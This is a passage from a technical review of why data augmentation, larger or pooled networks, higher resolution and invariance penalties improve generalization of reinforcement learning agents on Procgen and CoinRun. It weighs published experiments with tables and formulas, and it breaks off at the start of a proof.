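Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the methods may address similar causes of poor generalization. If they are right, the gain from augmentation is unlikely to come only from training on more varied images, since a weight penalty adds no images and gives much of the same benefit. The combination may instead have constrained the network too much, because a weight penalty that works best alone may be too strong when the agent also has to deal with altered images.

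### Longer curves from image classification

Geiping and colleagues could measure exchange rates over a much wider range because their examples were labelled images, which are cheaper to train on than game levels. They used CINIC-10, a dataset of about 200,000 small images, and trained the same kind of network on subsets of different sizes. Accuracy closely followed a power law,

$$f(x) = a x^{-c} + b,$$

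where $x$ is the number of images and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted separately for each augmentation.

The augmentation TrivialAug applies one of 14 common shape or colour changes at random, along with flips and crops. Its benefit peaked at 50,000 images, where it helped as much as about 100,000 extra images, then fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips helped less on small datasets but remained useful up to about 350,000 images, a figure extrapolated beyond the size of the dataset.

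Geiping and colleagues explain the difference by how varied the altered images are and how well they match real ones. TrivialAug produces a wide variety of images, but many look unlike anything in the dataset. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced every training image with one altered version. With two or four versions of each image, TrivialAug gave large gains, and a few versions produced most of the benefit of unlimited random alterations.

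The gain now shrinks in every unit, because even the number of extra images eventually falls. This doesn't show that the network failed to learn an invariance. An augmentation can also teach a network to ignore something useful, and the harm becomes more visible when there is enough real data to learn from. Similarly, in the toy game where colour mattered, ignoring colour helped with few levels and hurt with many.

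### Invariance explains only part of the gain

If augmentation helps only by teaching invariance, a network with the same invariance built in should do at least as well. Geiping and colleagues tested this with three kinds of network that treat an image and its mirror image identically. One averages its predictions for the two versions, another first converts every image to a standard orientation, and the third has the symmetry built into its filters.

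On small and medium datasets, an ordinary network trained with random flips beat all three flip-invariant networks, but they caught up as the dataset grew. The exchange rate rose for built-in invariance and fell for augmentation. So at least in this experiment, the part of augmentation's gain that shrank was the part that flip invariance could not explain.

Geiping and colleagues also found a case where augmentation helped even though the augmented images matched none of the test images. They made a dataset from rotated copies of ten images, one from each of ten classes, and the task was to recognize which image had been rotated. Flips and crops produce pictures that rotation alone cannot, but both reduced the error, crops by a large amount.

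Geiping and colleagues favour the explanation that random augmentation changes how training itself proceeds. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Some solutions are "flat", meaning that the weights can change considerably before the loss rises much, and researchers have associated flat solutions with better generalization. Geiping and colleagues measured flatness by moving the weights in random directions until the loss reached 1.0. Networks trained with random augmentation had flatter solutions than those trained without it.

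The randomness mattered as well as the altered images. When each training batch included several altered versions of the same image, the updates became less noisy and the solutions less flat. Larger datasets also produced flatter solutions without any augmentation, and with enough data all the networks reached similar flatness. For the weaker augmentations, flatness correlated strongly with the number of extra images they were worth. Augmentation and extra data may therefore be two ways to reach the same flat solution, which would be another reason for gains to shrink as levels are added, separate from invariance and coverage.

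The evidence on flatness is correlational and comes from a fixed set of labelled images. A reinforcement learning agent's data changes as the agent improves, and its updates are already noisy. It is unknown how much of RAD's or mixreg's gain comes from flatter solutions.

### When in training augmentation matters

The experiments on training noise also suggest that augmentation's effects change during training. Geiping and colleagues found that early updates were noisier without augmentation than with it. Later, the unaugmented networks began to overfit and their updates became much less noisy, while updates with random augmentation stayed noisy. Flatness correlated with the noise late in training.

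In reinforcement learning, when to start augmentation probably depends on its purpose. On the simulated walking task, the agent needed augmentation during training because it barely learned to walk without it, which would have left no good policy to improve afterwards. If an agent already plays its training levels well and only needs to ignore the backdrop, it may be possible to add variety later. Weltevrede and colleagues' distillation experiments support this, since copying an already trained robot-arm policy on a wider set of states improved generalization.

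Zhang and Guo trained with plain PPO for the first 50 of 3,054 rounds, then turned on their augmentation. They always used this delay, so their results don't show whether starting earlier or later would have been better. A method that improves learning might also lose its advantage if plain PPO trains long enough to catch up, so the tenfold difference in training length between RAD and mixreg matters when comparing their gains.

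### Gains that ordinary levels can't provide

The exchange rate can also become infinite. Geiping and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted images. $f_{\text{ref}}$ levelled off below the score reached with strong augmentations such as TrivialAug, so $f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}$ had no value at that score. No number of additional ordinary images could match those augmentations.

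Laskin and colleagues ran a similar test in a modified CoinRun. They trained agents on 500 levels that used half of the available themes (the styles of the backgrounds, floors, characters and moving obstacles) and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other themes. Random convolution, colour jitter and cutout-colour improved generalization more than crop did, but in ordinary BigFish, random convolution and colour jitter scored well below plain PPO.

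The games differ, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that recolouring can lower return when the test uses familiar colours and raise it when the test uses new ones. Adding levels with the same half of the themes would never show the agent the other half, so the usual level-count curve would not show this benefit.

A gain on new themes is closer to what we would expect from learned invariance, but more varied training could also explain it. Colour jitter might teach the agent to ignore colour, or it might happen to produce the colours of the unseen themes. Telling these explanations apart requires checking whether the agent acts the same way when only the theme changes.

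### Why shrinkage doesn't settle the question

A shrinking gain fits the diversity explanation, because the added levels provide the variety that augmentation had imitated. The gain could also shrink if augmentation had helped only because it produced invariance, since with enough levels PPO may learn to ignore backdrops without augmentation.

Gains must also shrink as the score approaches its maximum. Suppose an augmentation in CoinRun always helps as much as doubling the number of training levels. We can then find its effect by comparing the deeper network's score in the 2019 experiments for each training set with its score for one twice as large. The gains below use unrounded scores.

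| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | With the augmentation | Gain in points | Extra levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80.3% | 84.8% | 4.6 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 90.9% | 6.1 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 90.9% | 95.9% | 5.0 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 95.9% | 97.3% | 1.4 | 4,000 |
| 8,000 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.5 | 8,000 |

The gain rises to 6.1 points and then falls almost to zero, although the augmentation doubles the effective number of levels in every row. In the last row, it is equivalent to adding sixteen times as many levels as in the first, but it would look nearly useless on a benchmark that reports only scores.

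CoinRun also shows how the straight-line assumption for BigFish and StarPilot could fail. Its curve rises by about 5 points per doubling between 500 and 4,000 levels, then flattens. If PPO's curves in those two games flatten sooner than assumed, the augmentations there match the gain from more added levels than estimated earlier.

When scores are near the maximum, even a perfect method can improve them only slightly. With 8,000 CoinRun levels, the largest possible gain is 2.7 points, and PPO's score has a standard deviation of about 1 point across runs. An augmentation that made an agent completely invariant to backdrops could easily get the same score there as one that had no effect.

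## Why do larger or different networks generalize better?

Changing the network doesn't change the training levels or images, so any gain on unseen levels can't come directly from more varied training data. Variety can still contribute indirectly, because an agent that plays better survives longer and sees more of each training level. Several research groups have measured large gains from changing only the network, and these gains don't all seem to have the same cause.

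### Two CoinRun networks of similar size

The two networks in the 2019 CoinRun experiments differ more in design than in size. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns across the image. IMPALA-CNN has 15 layers with residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output so that information can skip the block. According to *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Nature-CNN has about 600,000 parameters (adjustable weights) and IMPALA-CNN about 622,000.

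The table shows the deeper network's lead in percentage points, calculated from Cobbe and colleagues' unrounded scores. The last column shows how much of its lead on unseen levels comes from a smaller generalization gap.

| Training levels | Lead on training levels | Lead on unseen levels | Due to smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
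| 2,000 | 5.2 | 15.3 | 10.2 |
| 4,000 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| 8,000 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| 16,000 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 7.2 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

With 100 training levels, the deeper and shallower networks are tied, although Cobbe and colleagues write that the deeper one does better with every training set. With 500, the deeper network is only slightly ahead on the training levels but almost 10 points ahead on unseen ones, so better mastery of the training levels explains little of its lead. With 16,000, most of its lead also appears on the training levels. The benefit of the deeper network therefore looks like better generalization with a few hundred training levels and better learning with many thousands.

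This division is rough. When trained on 500 levels, both networks complete nearly all of them, so their training scores would differ little even if one had learned more than the other. And with thousands of levels, a network needs skills that work across levels to get a high training score.

The deeper network did slightly better with 1,000 training levels than the small one did with 8,000. With 2,000, it did about as well as the small network with an unlimited supply. When the deeper network had more than 2,000 levels, the small one could not match it with any number of levels, given the same amount of training. A fixed invariance, like ignoring colour in the toy game, would multiply the effective number of levels by the same factor however many levels there were. That is inconsistent with both the tie at 100 levels and the deeper network's 7-point lead in training on unlimited levels.

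Cobbe and colleagues also tried a larger version, IMPALA-Large, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer. It did better still, with both 500 and unlimited levels. Enlarging the network further brought diminishing returns, and training could take much longer.

### Wider networks in Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 16 Procgen games, using the IMPALA network with one, two and four times the usual number of channels. They trained agents on the usual 500 hard levels, with three seeds. When they multiplied the channels by $k$, they divided the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ and kept all other settings the same. They also tried other batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data, but found no obvious gains.

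Wider networks did better on unseen levels, though the gain was much larger in some games than in others. Wider networks also learned faster when trained on unlimited levels. The Nature network almost completely failed to train, so we can't infer much about generalization from its poor results on new levels.

Adding depth may be a more efficient way to enlarge a network than adding width, at least in some tasks. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports that in three goal-reaching environments, doubling the depth from four layers to eight gave better results than any increase in width at four layers. On the simulated humanoid, eight layers of width 256 beat four layers of width 2,048. But that comparison measures success at reaching goals, so it doesn't show whether depth narrows a generalization gap.

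### What each explanation predicts

A different network could help an agent learn its training levels better. It could also be biased toward simpler rules, have a useful invariance built in, or receive more information about what is happening in the game. These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Return on training levels | Return on unseen levels | Benefit with unlimited levels |
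|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning | Rises | Rises by a similar amount | Yes |
| Simpler rules | Stays the same or falls | Rises | Little |
| Built-in invariance | Stays the same, or rises if learning gets faster | Rises most where the nuisance factor varies | Only if learning gets faster |
| More information | Rises | Rises | Yes |

Training and test curves can at best separate these four explanations into two pairs. Better learning and more information both raise the two curves together, while simpler rules and built-in invariance can both raise the test curve alone. To tell apart the explanations within each pair, researchers have to examine what the network responds to or change its input.

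### A bias toward simpler rules

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* trained 16 networks, most of them designed for image classification, on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached a training return of about 10, the maximum, but their returns on unseen levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. Better learning of the training levels can't explain these differences. Size doesn't explain them either, since standard residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on unseen levels. The scores are rounded to the nearest half point, so small differences mean little.

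To study the cause, the researchers used a linear control problem where they could calculate the best policy. The agent doesn't see the state $s$ directly. It sees a signal, which encodes $s$ in the same way on every level, and a much longer "noise" part, which also encodes $s$ but in a way that is different on each level. Suppose $Ps$ is the best action. On a single training level, the agent can take a share $\alpha$ of its action from the signal and the rest from the noise:

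$$a = \alpha Ps + (1-\alpha)Ps = Ps.$$

Every value of $\alpha$ works perfectly in training. On a new level, the agent can't decode the noise, so only the $\alpha Ps$ part is reliable. Only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ is invariant.

The researchers then made the policy larger by adding more linear layers or widening them. This doesn't let the policy represent new rules, because several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. But both changes reduced the generalization gap and made the weights of the combined policy smaller. The extra layers changed which of the many perfect solutions training found.

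A simplified calculation shows why small weights might help. With $m$ training levels whose noise encodings don't overlap, the policy needs a separate set of noise weights for each level but only one set for the signal. The total squared size of its weights is proportional to

$$\alpha^2 + m(1-\alpha)^2,$$

which is smallest when $\alpha = m/(m+1)$. The policy with the smallest weights takes half of its action from the signal after training on one level, 90% after nine levels and 99% after 99. In this idealized case, a preference for small weights produces invariance only in combination with varied training. That would fit the tie between the two CoinRun networks at 100 levels, though a platform game is very different from linear control.

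The effect was less regular with nonlinear networks on standard control tasks. Extra width or depth often helped, but how much depended on the task and the activation function. The results were clearer when the researchers tested image networks on artificial images made from the state of a control task, half signal and half noise. IMPALA-Large again generalized best, followed by IMPALA and then Nature. These images looked nothing like a game, so the deeper networks' advantage isn't specific to game graphics.

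In another experiment, the agents saw only the noise half, so they could succeed in training only by memorizing each level's encoding. Networks with more layers were worse at this. On the linear control problem, the Nature network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize two but not five, and IMPALA-Large couldn't memorize even two. This result can't simply carry over to CoinRun, because IMPALA completed nearly all of its 100 training levels there but only two-thirds of unseen ones.

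The researchers also found that larger fully connected networks do better in CoinRun. But these agents trained on unlimited levels, so the larger networks could be doing better either because they learn better or because they learn simpler rules. We also don't have a good way to measure how simple a network's rule is. The researchers borrowed measures of network size from supervised learning theory, but these grew far too quickly with added layers to predict the generalization gap.

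Some evidence also suggests that IMPALA, the better network, hadn't learned to ignore a nuisance factor. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, agents trained on 47 levels relied heavily on the on-screen timer and score, which change as the agent advances. Agents that saw only the timer and score could still reach the target reward in training. Covering this display during training raised the Nature network's average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 and IMPALA's from 1,130 to 1,250. If IMPALA's advantage had come from ignoring the display, covering it should have helped Nature more. It helped IMPALA at least as much, although the difference between the two gains is within the variation between runs.

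### Building in tolerance to shifts

*Impoola* changes one step of the IMPALA network. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. IMPALA flattens these maps into one long list, so the next layer has a separate weight for every pattern at every position. It has to learn what a fish means in the top left corner separately from what it means in the bottom right. Impoola replaces each $H \times W$ map $F^c$ with its average,

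$$g^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}F^c_{ij},$$

which is called global average pooling. If everything in the image shifts a few pixels to the right, the patterns in the feature maps shift too, but the averages stay nearly the same. (They can change a little because the earlier layers shrink the image and treat its edges differently.) With twice the standard number of channels, pooling reduces the list from 4,096 numbers to 64 and the whole network from 1.44 million parameters to 0.41 million.

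The idea arose partly by accident, when a programming mistake removed most of the weights applied to the flattened list and the agent still played well.

They then measured invariance directly in BigFish, where the agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. They moved all the fish together by up to eight pixels while the background stayed still, then added up the changes in the action probabilities:

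$$\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid o_{\text{original}}) - \pi(a \mid o_{\text{shifted}})\big|.$$

A perfectly invariant policy would have a sensitivity score of zero. The best action should rarely change, because the fish keep their positions relative to one another and the researchers used images where the agent was near the centre. The flattening network's probabilities changed a lot, while the pooling network's changed much less. Keeping only the maximum of each map gives an equally short list, but it reduced the sensitivity less than averaging did.

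The scores across games partly support the invariance explanation. Pooling helped most in games where the character moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the character, the flattening network did better on easy levels, especially early in training. An obstacle's position in the image is useful in these games because it shows how far away the obstacle is. But the flattening network had no advantage in CaveFlyer, which also keeps the character centred. Averaging each map down to a 2 by 2 grid, which keeps some information about position, did better than flattening but worse than full pooling in games where the character moves around the screen. It matched flattening in games where the view follows the character.

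On 200 easy levels, the pooling and flattening networks had similar training returns, but the pooling network did clearly better on unseen levels, as we would expect if pooling builds in an invariance. On 1,000 hard levels, pooling raised returns on both training and unseen levels. It also helped when training levels were unlimited, so it must have made learning easier too. The largest pooling network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest flattening network and had 35% fewer parameters. However, it had four times the standard number of channels and the flattening network had three times, so pooling may not explain the whole improvement.

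Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same change and explained its benefit without invariance. They trained Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, on Atari games, where the agent trains and tests on the same game. Widening the whole network hurt performance, and widening only the layer that reads the flattened list hurt it about as much. Many neurons in that layer were dormant, meaning they had almost no output. Pooling left fewer dormant neurons and made wider networks beneficial. Removing 90% of the layer's weights did the same, though it builds in no tolerance to shifts. Sokar and Castro conclude that the benefit comes from a small, well-structured connection between the convolutional layers and the rest of the network.

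Pooling's gain on Atari shows that it can help even without new levels. Invariance could still explain this gain, because objects also move around within a single game, and an agent that recognizes them anywhere has less to learn. The pruning result is harder to explain by invariance. But *Impoola* found that pruning a PPO agent's network didn't improve its performance on unseen Procgen levels. The paper suggests that pruning may suit value-based algorithms such as Rainbow, or may need longer training. Both mechanisms probably contribute to pooling's gain in Procgen, but these experiments can't determine how much each contributes.

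### Sharper images

A network can also generalize better because its input images are more detailed. At the standard 64 by 64 pixels, it can be hard to tell which way the agent's fish is facing in BigFish. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, built a version of Procgen that draws the same levels at other resolutions. They trained PPO with both kinds of network at five resolutions, from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, and at three network widths. The images show the same area of the level at every resolution, so raising the resolution adds only detail.

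On easy levels, the pooling network improved with resolution, while the flattening network mostly didn't. With each network at its best resolution and width, the pooling network scored 28% higher. One likely reason is that the flattened list grows with the image. Going from 64 to 112 pixels roughly triples the number of weights in the layer that takes the list as input, while the pooling network stays the same size. On hard levels, where agents had more room to improve, both networks did better at higher resolution.

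The gains were largest in games where small or distant objects matter to the agent. Low resolution may have made different situations look alike in these games, which would explain the pattern without invariance or more varied levels. Higher resolution also focused the policy's attention more on important objects, according to maps of which pixels most influenced its actions. Like Laskin and colleagues' activation maps, these maps don't directly test invariance.

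### More frames and 3D convolutions

Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, gave agents several recent frames at once. A single frame doesn't show whether an enemy is moving left or right, and two levels can look identical for a moment but require different actions. Ordinary convolutions would merge all the frames in the first layer, so they used 3D convolutions, which detect patterns across short stretches of time as well as across the image.

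The baseline was VSOP, an algorithm that explores by using dropout to represent its uncertainty about the best policy. Agents trained on the usual 200 easy levels, with five seeds and the same settings for all 16 games. The main measure was the optimality gap, which is how far the average normalized return falls short of 1. The agents differed as follows:

| | VSOP | VSOP-3D | VSOP-3D+ |
|---|---|---|---|
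| Frames | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Convolutions | 2D | 3D | 3D |
| Channels | Standard | Standard | Double |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 2,048 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch of play | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.0002 |

VSOP-3D did significantly better than VSOP on unseen levels, and VSOP-3D+ did better still. The optimality gap fell from 0.58 with VSOP to 0.36 with VSOP-3D+, and the median normalized return rose from 0.44 to 0.75. The exceptions were Jumper and CaveFlyer, where the new networks performed about as well as the baseline, and Plunder, where they did worse.

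VSOP-3D+ differs from VSOP-3D in five ways. Jesson and Jiang had to adjust the training settings because of limited computing power, and they acknowledge they couldn't test the number of frames and channels separately. So the extra improvement could come from either of these changes or from the new settings.

Adding eight frames and 3D convolutions to PPO didn't give the same improvement, and made performance worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang hypothesize that PPO doesn't collect informative data fast enough to benefit from a more powerful network, and that the network may instead memorize repeated observations. VSOP explores better, so it may collect the varied data required to benefit from such a network. If that's right, a better network and more varied experience would work together, much as small weights and extra levels do in the linear control problem.

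However, the PPO experiment is weak evidence about network size because its network had the standard number of channels. Wider networks have helped other PPO agents, both on 500 hard levels in the original Procgen experiments and on 200 easy levels with pooling. The failure may have more to do with the frames or the 3D convolutions. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that giving PPO four stacked frames made little difference in most games. Adding memory to the network helped in Jumper but made training unstable in Leaper and Ninja.

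If VSOP-3D's return also rose on the training levels, the simplest explanation for its gain would be that the agents had more information about the past. Jesson and Jiang report returns only on unseen levels, so we can't tell whether the new network narrowed the generalization gap or just made the agents better at the games overall.

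## Do methods designed to produce invariance actually produce it?

Pooling makes a network more tolerant of shifts as a side effect of its design. Other methods train for invariance explicitly, usually by penalizing the agent when an irrelevant change alters its outputs or internal features. Researchers mostly judge these methods by return on unseen levels, but return can rise for many other reasons. Testing for invariance requires changing only the irrelevant factor and checking whether the policy's output changes, ideally using a change that the agent didn't train on.

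### DrAC's consistency penalty

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a flaw in the way RAD combines augmentation with PPO. PPO weights each recorded action by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. RAD shows the altered picture $f(s)$ to the new policy but takes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the original picture. If the agent jumps with probability 0.9 on the original and 0.3 on a recoloured copy, the ratio starts at one third, and PPO reacts as if the policy had already moved a long way.

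Their method, DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic), keeps altered pictures out of this ratio and uses them only in two penalties:

$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid f(s))\big], \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $V(s)$ is the value function, which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate future return. DrAC maximizes the usual PPO objective minus a multiple of $G_\pi + G_V$.

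The policy term penalises violations of the invariance equation and is zero exactly when the alteration leaves every action probability unchanged. But it only covers alterations that $f$ can produce, so an agent that trains with crop is penalised for sensitivity to shifts but not to colour. Crop was the most effective augmentation in half of the 16 Procgen games. A version called UCB-DrAC chooses among eight augmentations during training, favouring those that recently led to high returns and giving a bonus to those it has rarely used.

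The table shows average returns as a percentage of PPO's, after training on 200 easy levels. All the augmented agents except UCB-DrAC use the best single augmentation for each game.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Augmentation without penalties (RAD) | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| Value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| Policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| Both penalties (DrAC) | 119.6 | 138.1 |
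| Both penalties, augmentation chosen during training (UCB-DrAC) | 118.9 | 139.7 |

Plain augmentation achieved 31 points of DrAC's 38-point gain. The policy penalty, which directly enforces invariance, did slightly worse on its own than plain augmentation. That difference could easily be chance, since the standard deviations are about 9 points over ten runs, but it is no evidence that enforcing invariance is what raises return.

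The penalties made a much bigger difference with harsher augmentations. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD with grayscale or random convolution did far worse than PPO, while DrAC with the same augmentations did about as well as PPO or better. Laskin and colleagues' StarPilot agents had also done badly with these two augmentations. Some of that harm evidently came from how RAD fed the augmented images to PPO, rather than from information the images had lost.

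### Swapping the background

Raileanu and colleagues also tested invariance directly. They took observations from training levels, replaced the background with one from a different Procgen game, and compared the policy's action probabilities before and after. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

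which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Averaged over all the games, it was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC.

This is fairly good evidence of invariance to new values. None of the eight augmentations pastes in another game's scenery, so the agents had not trained on these pictures. Some of the backgrounds even contain trees or planets that an agent could mistake for objects in the game. But the layouts came from training levels, so the test doesn't show how the policies respond to a new background on an unfamiliar layout.

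The invariance is also far from complete. Suppose an agent has only two actions and jumps with probability 0.9 on the original background. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.16 means the probability of jumping falls to about 0.38 on the new background, and 0.25 means it falls to about 0.23. (With base-2 logarithms, the figures are 0.48 and 0.35.) The divergences are averages, so UCB-DrAC agents may behave the same in most situations and completely differently in a few.

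A second test uses the network's internal features to match each observation to its nearest neighbour among observations with the same layout but a different background. It then matches that neighbour back, and the observation passes if this second match returns to it. The pass rate was 20.5% for PPO, 24.4% for RAD and 27.7% for UCB-DrAC. The methods ranked in the same order as before, and most observations failed under all three.

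DrAC makes policies less sensitive to backgrounds, but RAD, which has no invariance penalty, achieves two-thirds of the same reduction in policy divergence. These figures are averages over 16 games, so they don't show whether return rose most in the games where sensitivity fell most. Without that comparison, the drop in sensitivity could be a by-product of better training.

### How a value function gives away the level

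Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace some overfitting to the value function. PPO agents usually use one network to produce both the action probabilities and the value estimate, so both rely on the same internal features. But an accurate value estimate can require information that isn't needed to choose actions.

Their example is two levels of Ninja, a platform game where the goal is always to the right and is worth 10. The opening screens show the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, one on a black background and the other on a blue one. The right move is the same in both. But the PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, and with the usual discount of 0.999 per step, the two openings are worth

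$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

The agent can't tell from the visible part of the level how far away the goal is. It can predict both values correctly only by recognizing the level, for example by learning that levels with black backgrounds have slightly higher values. The policy then receives features that distinguish black from blue, and may come to depend on them.

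PPO agents do seem to recognize levels. When an agent had trained on 200 levels, its value estimate rose almost linearly as it progressed through a Ninja level, as though the estimate reflected the number of steps left. This pattern disappeared after training on 10,000 levels. Value estimates for opening screens also generally varied less between levels as the number of training levels grew.

It is harder to show that this harms the policy. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that, in most games, the agents with less accurate value estimates did better on unseen levels. But the number of levels could produce this correlation by itself, because more levels both make values harder to memorize and improve generalization. Their comparison of different networks, all trained on 200 levels, is better evidence.

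### Separate networks and an adversarial loss

Giving the policy and the value function separate networks does not solve the problem on its own, because the policy's training signal is sparse and noisy, and a shared network learns much about the game from the value estimates. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, therefore trains the policy network to also predict the advantage, which is how much more return an action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. Moving right has about the same advantage in both Ninja levels, so predicting it depends less on identifying the level.

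Performance was worse when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, even with a separate value function. It was also worse when a single shared network predicted both. The gain therefore doesn't come just from a better value estimate, and adding advantages doesn't help much while value estimates still shape the policy's features. This supports the paper's account of the problem, though the paper acknowledges that it has no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

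IDAAC adds an explicit invariance loss to DAAC. A second network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from one episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first came earlier. The policy's feature layers train against it by minimizing

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - D),$$

which is lowest at $D = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the discriminator can only guess. Features that don't reveal how far the agent has progressed can't reveal how many steps remain, and should therefore say less about which level it is.

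IDAAC is DAAC with an added loss meant to produce invariance, and that loss added almost nothing to performance on unseen levels. On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC averaged 162.3 and IDAAC 163.7, with standard deviations of about 6 over ten runs. Raileanu and Fergus tried six weights for the loss, from 0.001 to 0.2, and the lowest worked best on Procgen.

Progress through a level is only a stand-in for a nuisance factor, and Raileanu and Fergus expect the loss to help mainly where the agent sees only part of a level, has a goal to reach and plays levels of different lengths. On simulated robot tasks with videos playing in the background, a larger loss weight of 0.1 worked best. DAAC and IDAAC both beat PPO and UCB-DrAC on these tasks when tested with background videos held out of training. This tests generalization better than the similar experiment in the DrAC paper, where the score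 included backgrounds from the training set.

### Steadier features, similar policies

To measure invariance in IDAAC, Raileanu and Fergus collected 1,000 observations from 20 training levels in each of the games Ninja, Jumper and Climber. They made ten copies of each observation with different backgrounds and recorded how much each agent's features, predictions and action probabilities changed.

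Among agents trained on 200 levels, DAAC and IDAAC had features that changed less than PPO's and advantage predictions that changed less than PPO's value predictions. But the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods. The definition of invariance used here concerns the policy, so by that definition the test showed no clear improvement over PPO.

Raileanu and Fergus regard the policy comparison as inconclusive because some Procgen actions do the same thing. In Ninja, for example, two actions move the agent right, so a policy that switches from one to the other has a large divergence even though the agent behaves identically. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to DrAC's divergence scores. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before comparing policies could fix the problem.

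Comparing features also has problems, because distances between feature vectors depend on the vectors' scale, and one network's features may be smaller than another's. Comparing advantages with values is even riskier, because an advantage is a difference between two returns. It will often be much smaller than a value and change by much less.

Training PPO on 50 times as many ordinary levels (10,000) sometimes produced more invariance to backgrounds than IDAAC, a method designed to produce it.

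### Where IDAAC gains, and where invariance can't help

Raileanu and Fergus report returns for each game on both sets of levels, which helps to show what kind of improvement each method made.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, unseen | UCB-DrAC, training | UCB-DrAC, unseen | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
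| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Two of IDAAC's largest gains were in Plunder, where it improved by 18.1 on unseen levels and 18.5 on training levels, and in BigFish, where it improved by 14.8 on unseen levels and 12.6 on training levels. Most of each gain looks like better learning of the game as a whole.

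In Maze, by contrast, IDAAC reduced the generalization gap from 3.6 to 0.8, but return on unseen levels rose by just 0.1. The gap shrank because the agent got much worse on its training levels, and DAAC, which lacks the adversarial loss, had nearly the same drop there. In Heist, the gap fell from 4.6 to 1.0, but IDAAC's return of 3.5 on unseen levels is barely above the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play.

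Invariance should help little in Maze, because the agent has to find a route to a goal and the walls determine the route. An agent can ignore the colour of the walls, but it still needs their layout to work out where to go. Zisselman and colleagues (2023) argue that invariance methods fail on games such as Maze, and propose a method called ExpGen, in which agents learn to explore instead. In a new maze, searching systematically helps even an agent that can't tell which route is right.

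This argument puts a limit on what invariance can achieve, but it does not show that the methods fail to produce invariance. A policy could be invariant to every colour in Maze and still score 5.5. The argument also concerns games where the difficulty lies in the layout, and it has little bearing on games like Ninja, where scenery may mislead the agent. Scores of 6.3 for UCB-DrAC and 5.5 for PPO suggest that such methods may help a little even in Maze.

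### A proof of approximate invariance

Weltevrede and colleagues' theory of distilled policies makes a claim about invariance itself. Their bound on lost return requires the best action to stay the same under the symmetry. It also requires the states that an optimal policy visits across all levels to be exactly the copies $g \cdot s$ made by applying every transformation $g$ in a group $G$ (such as all rotations) to a base set of states, while the training levels contain only the copies made by a smaller group $B$ (such as quarter turns).

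The proof has three steps:

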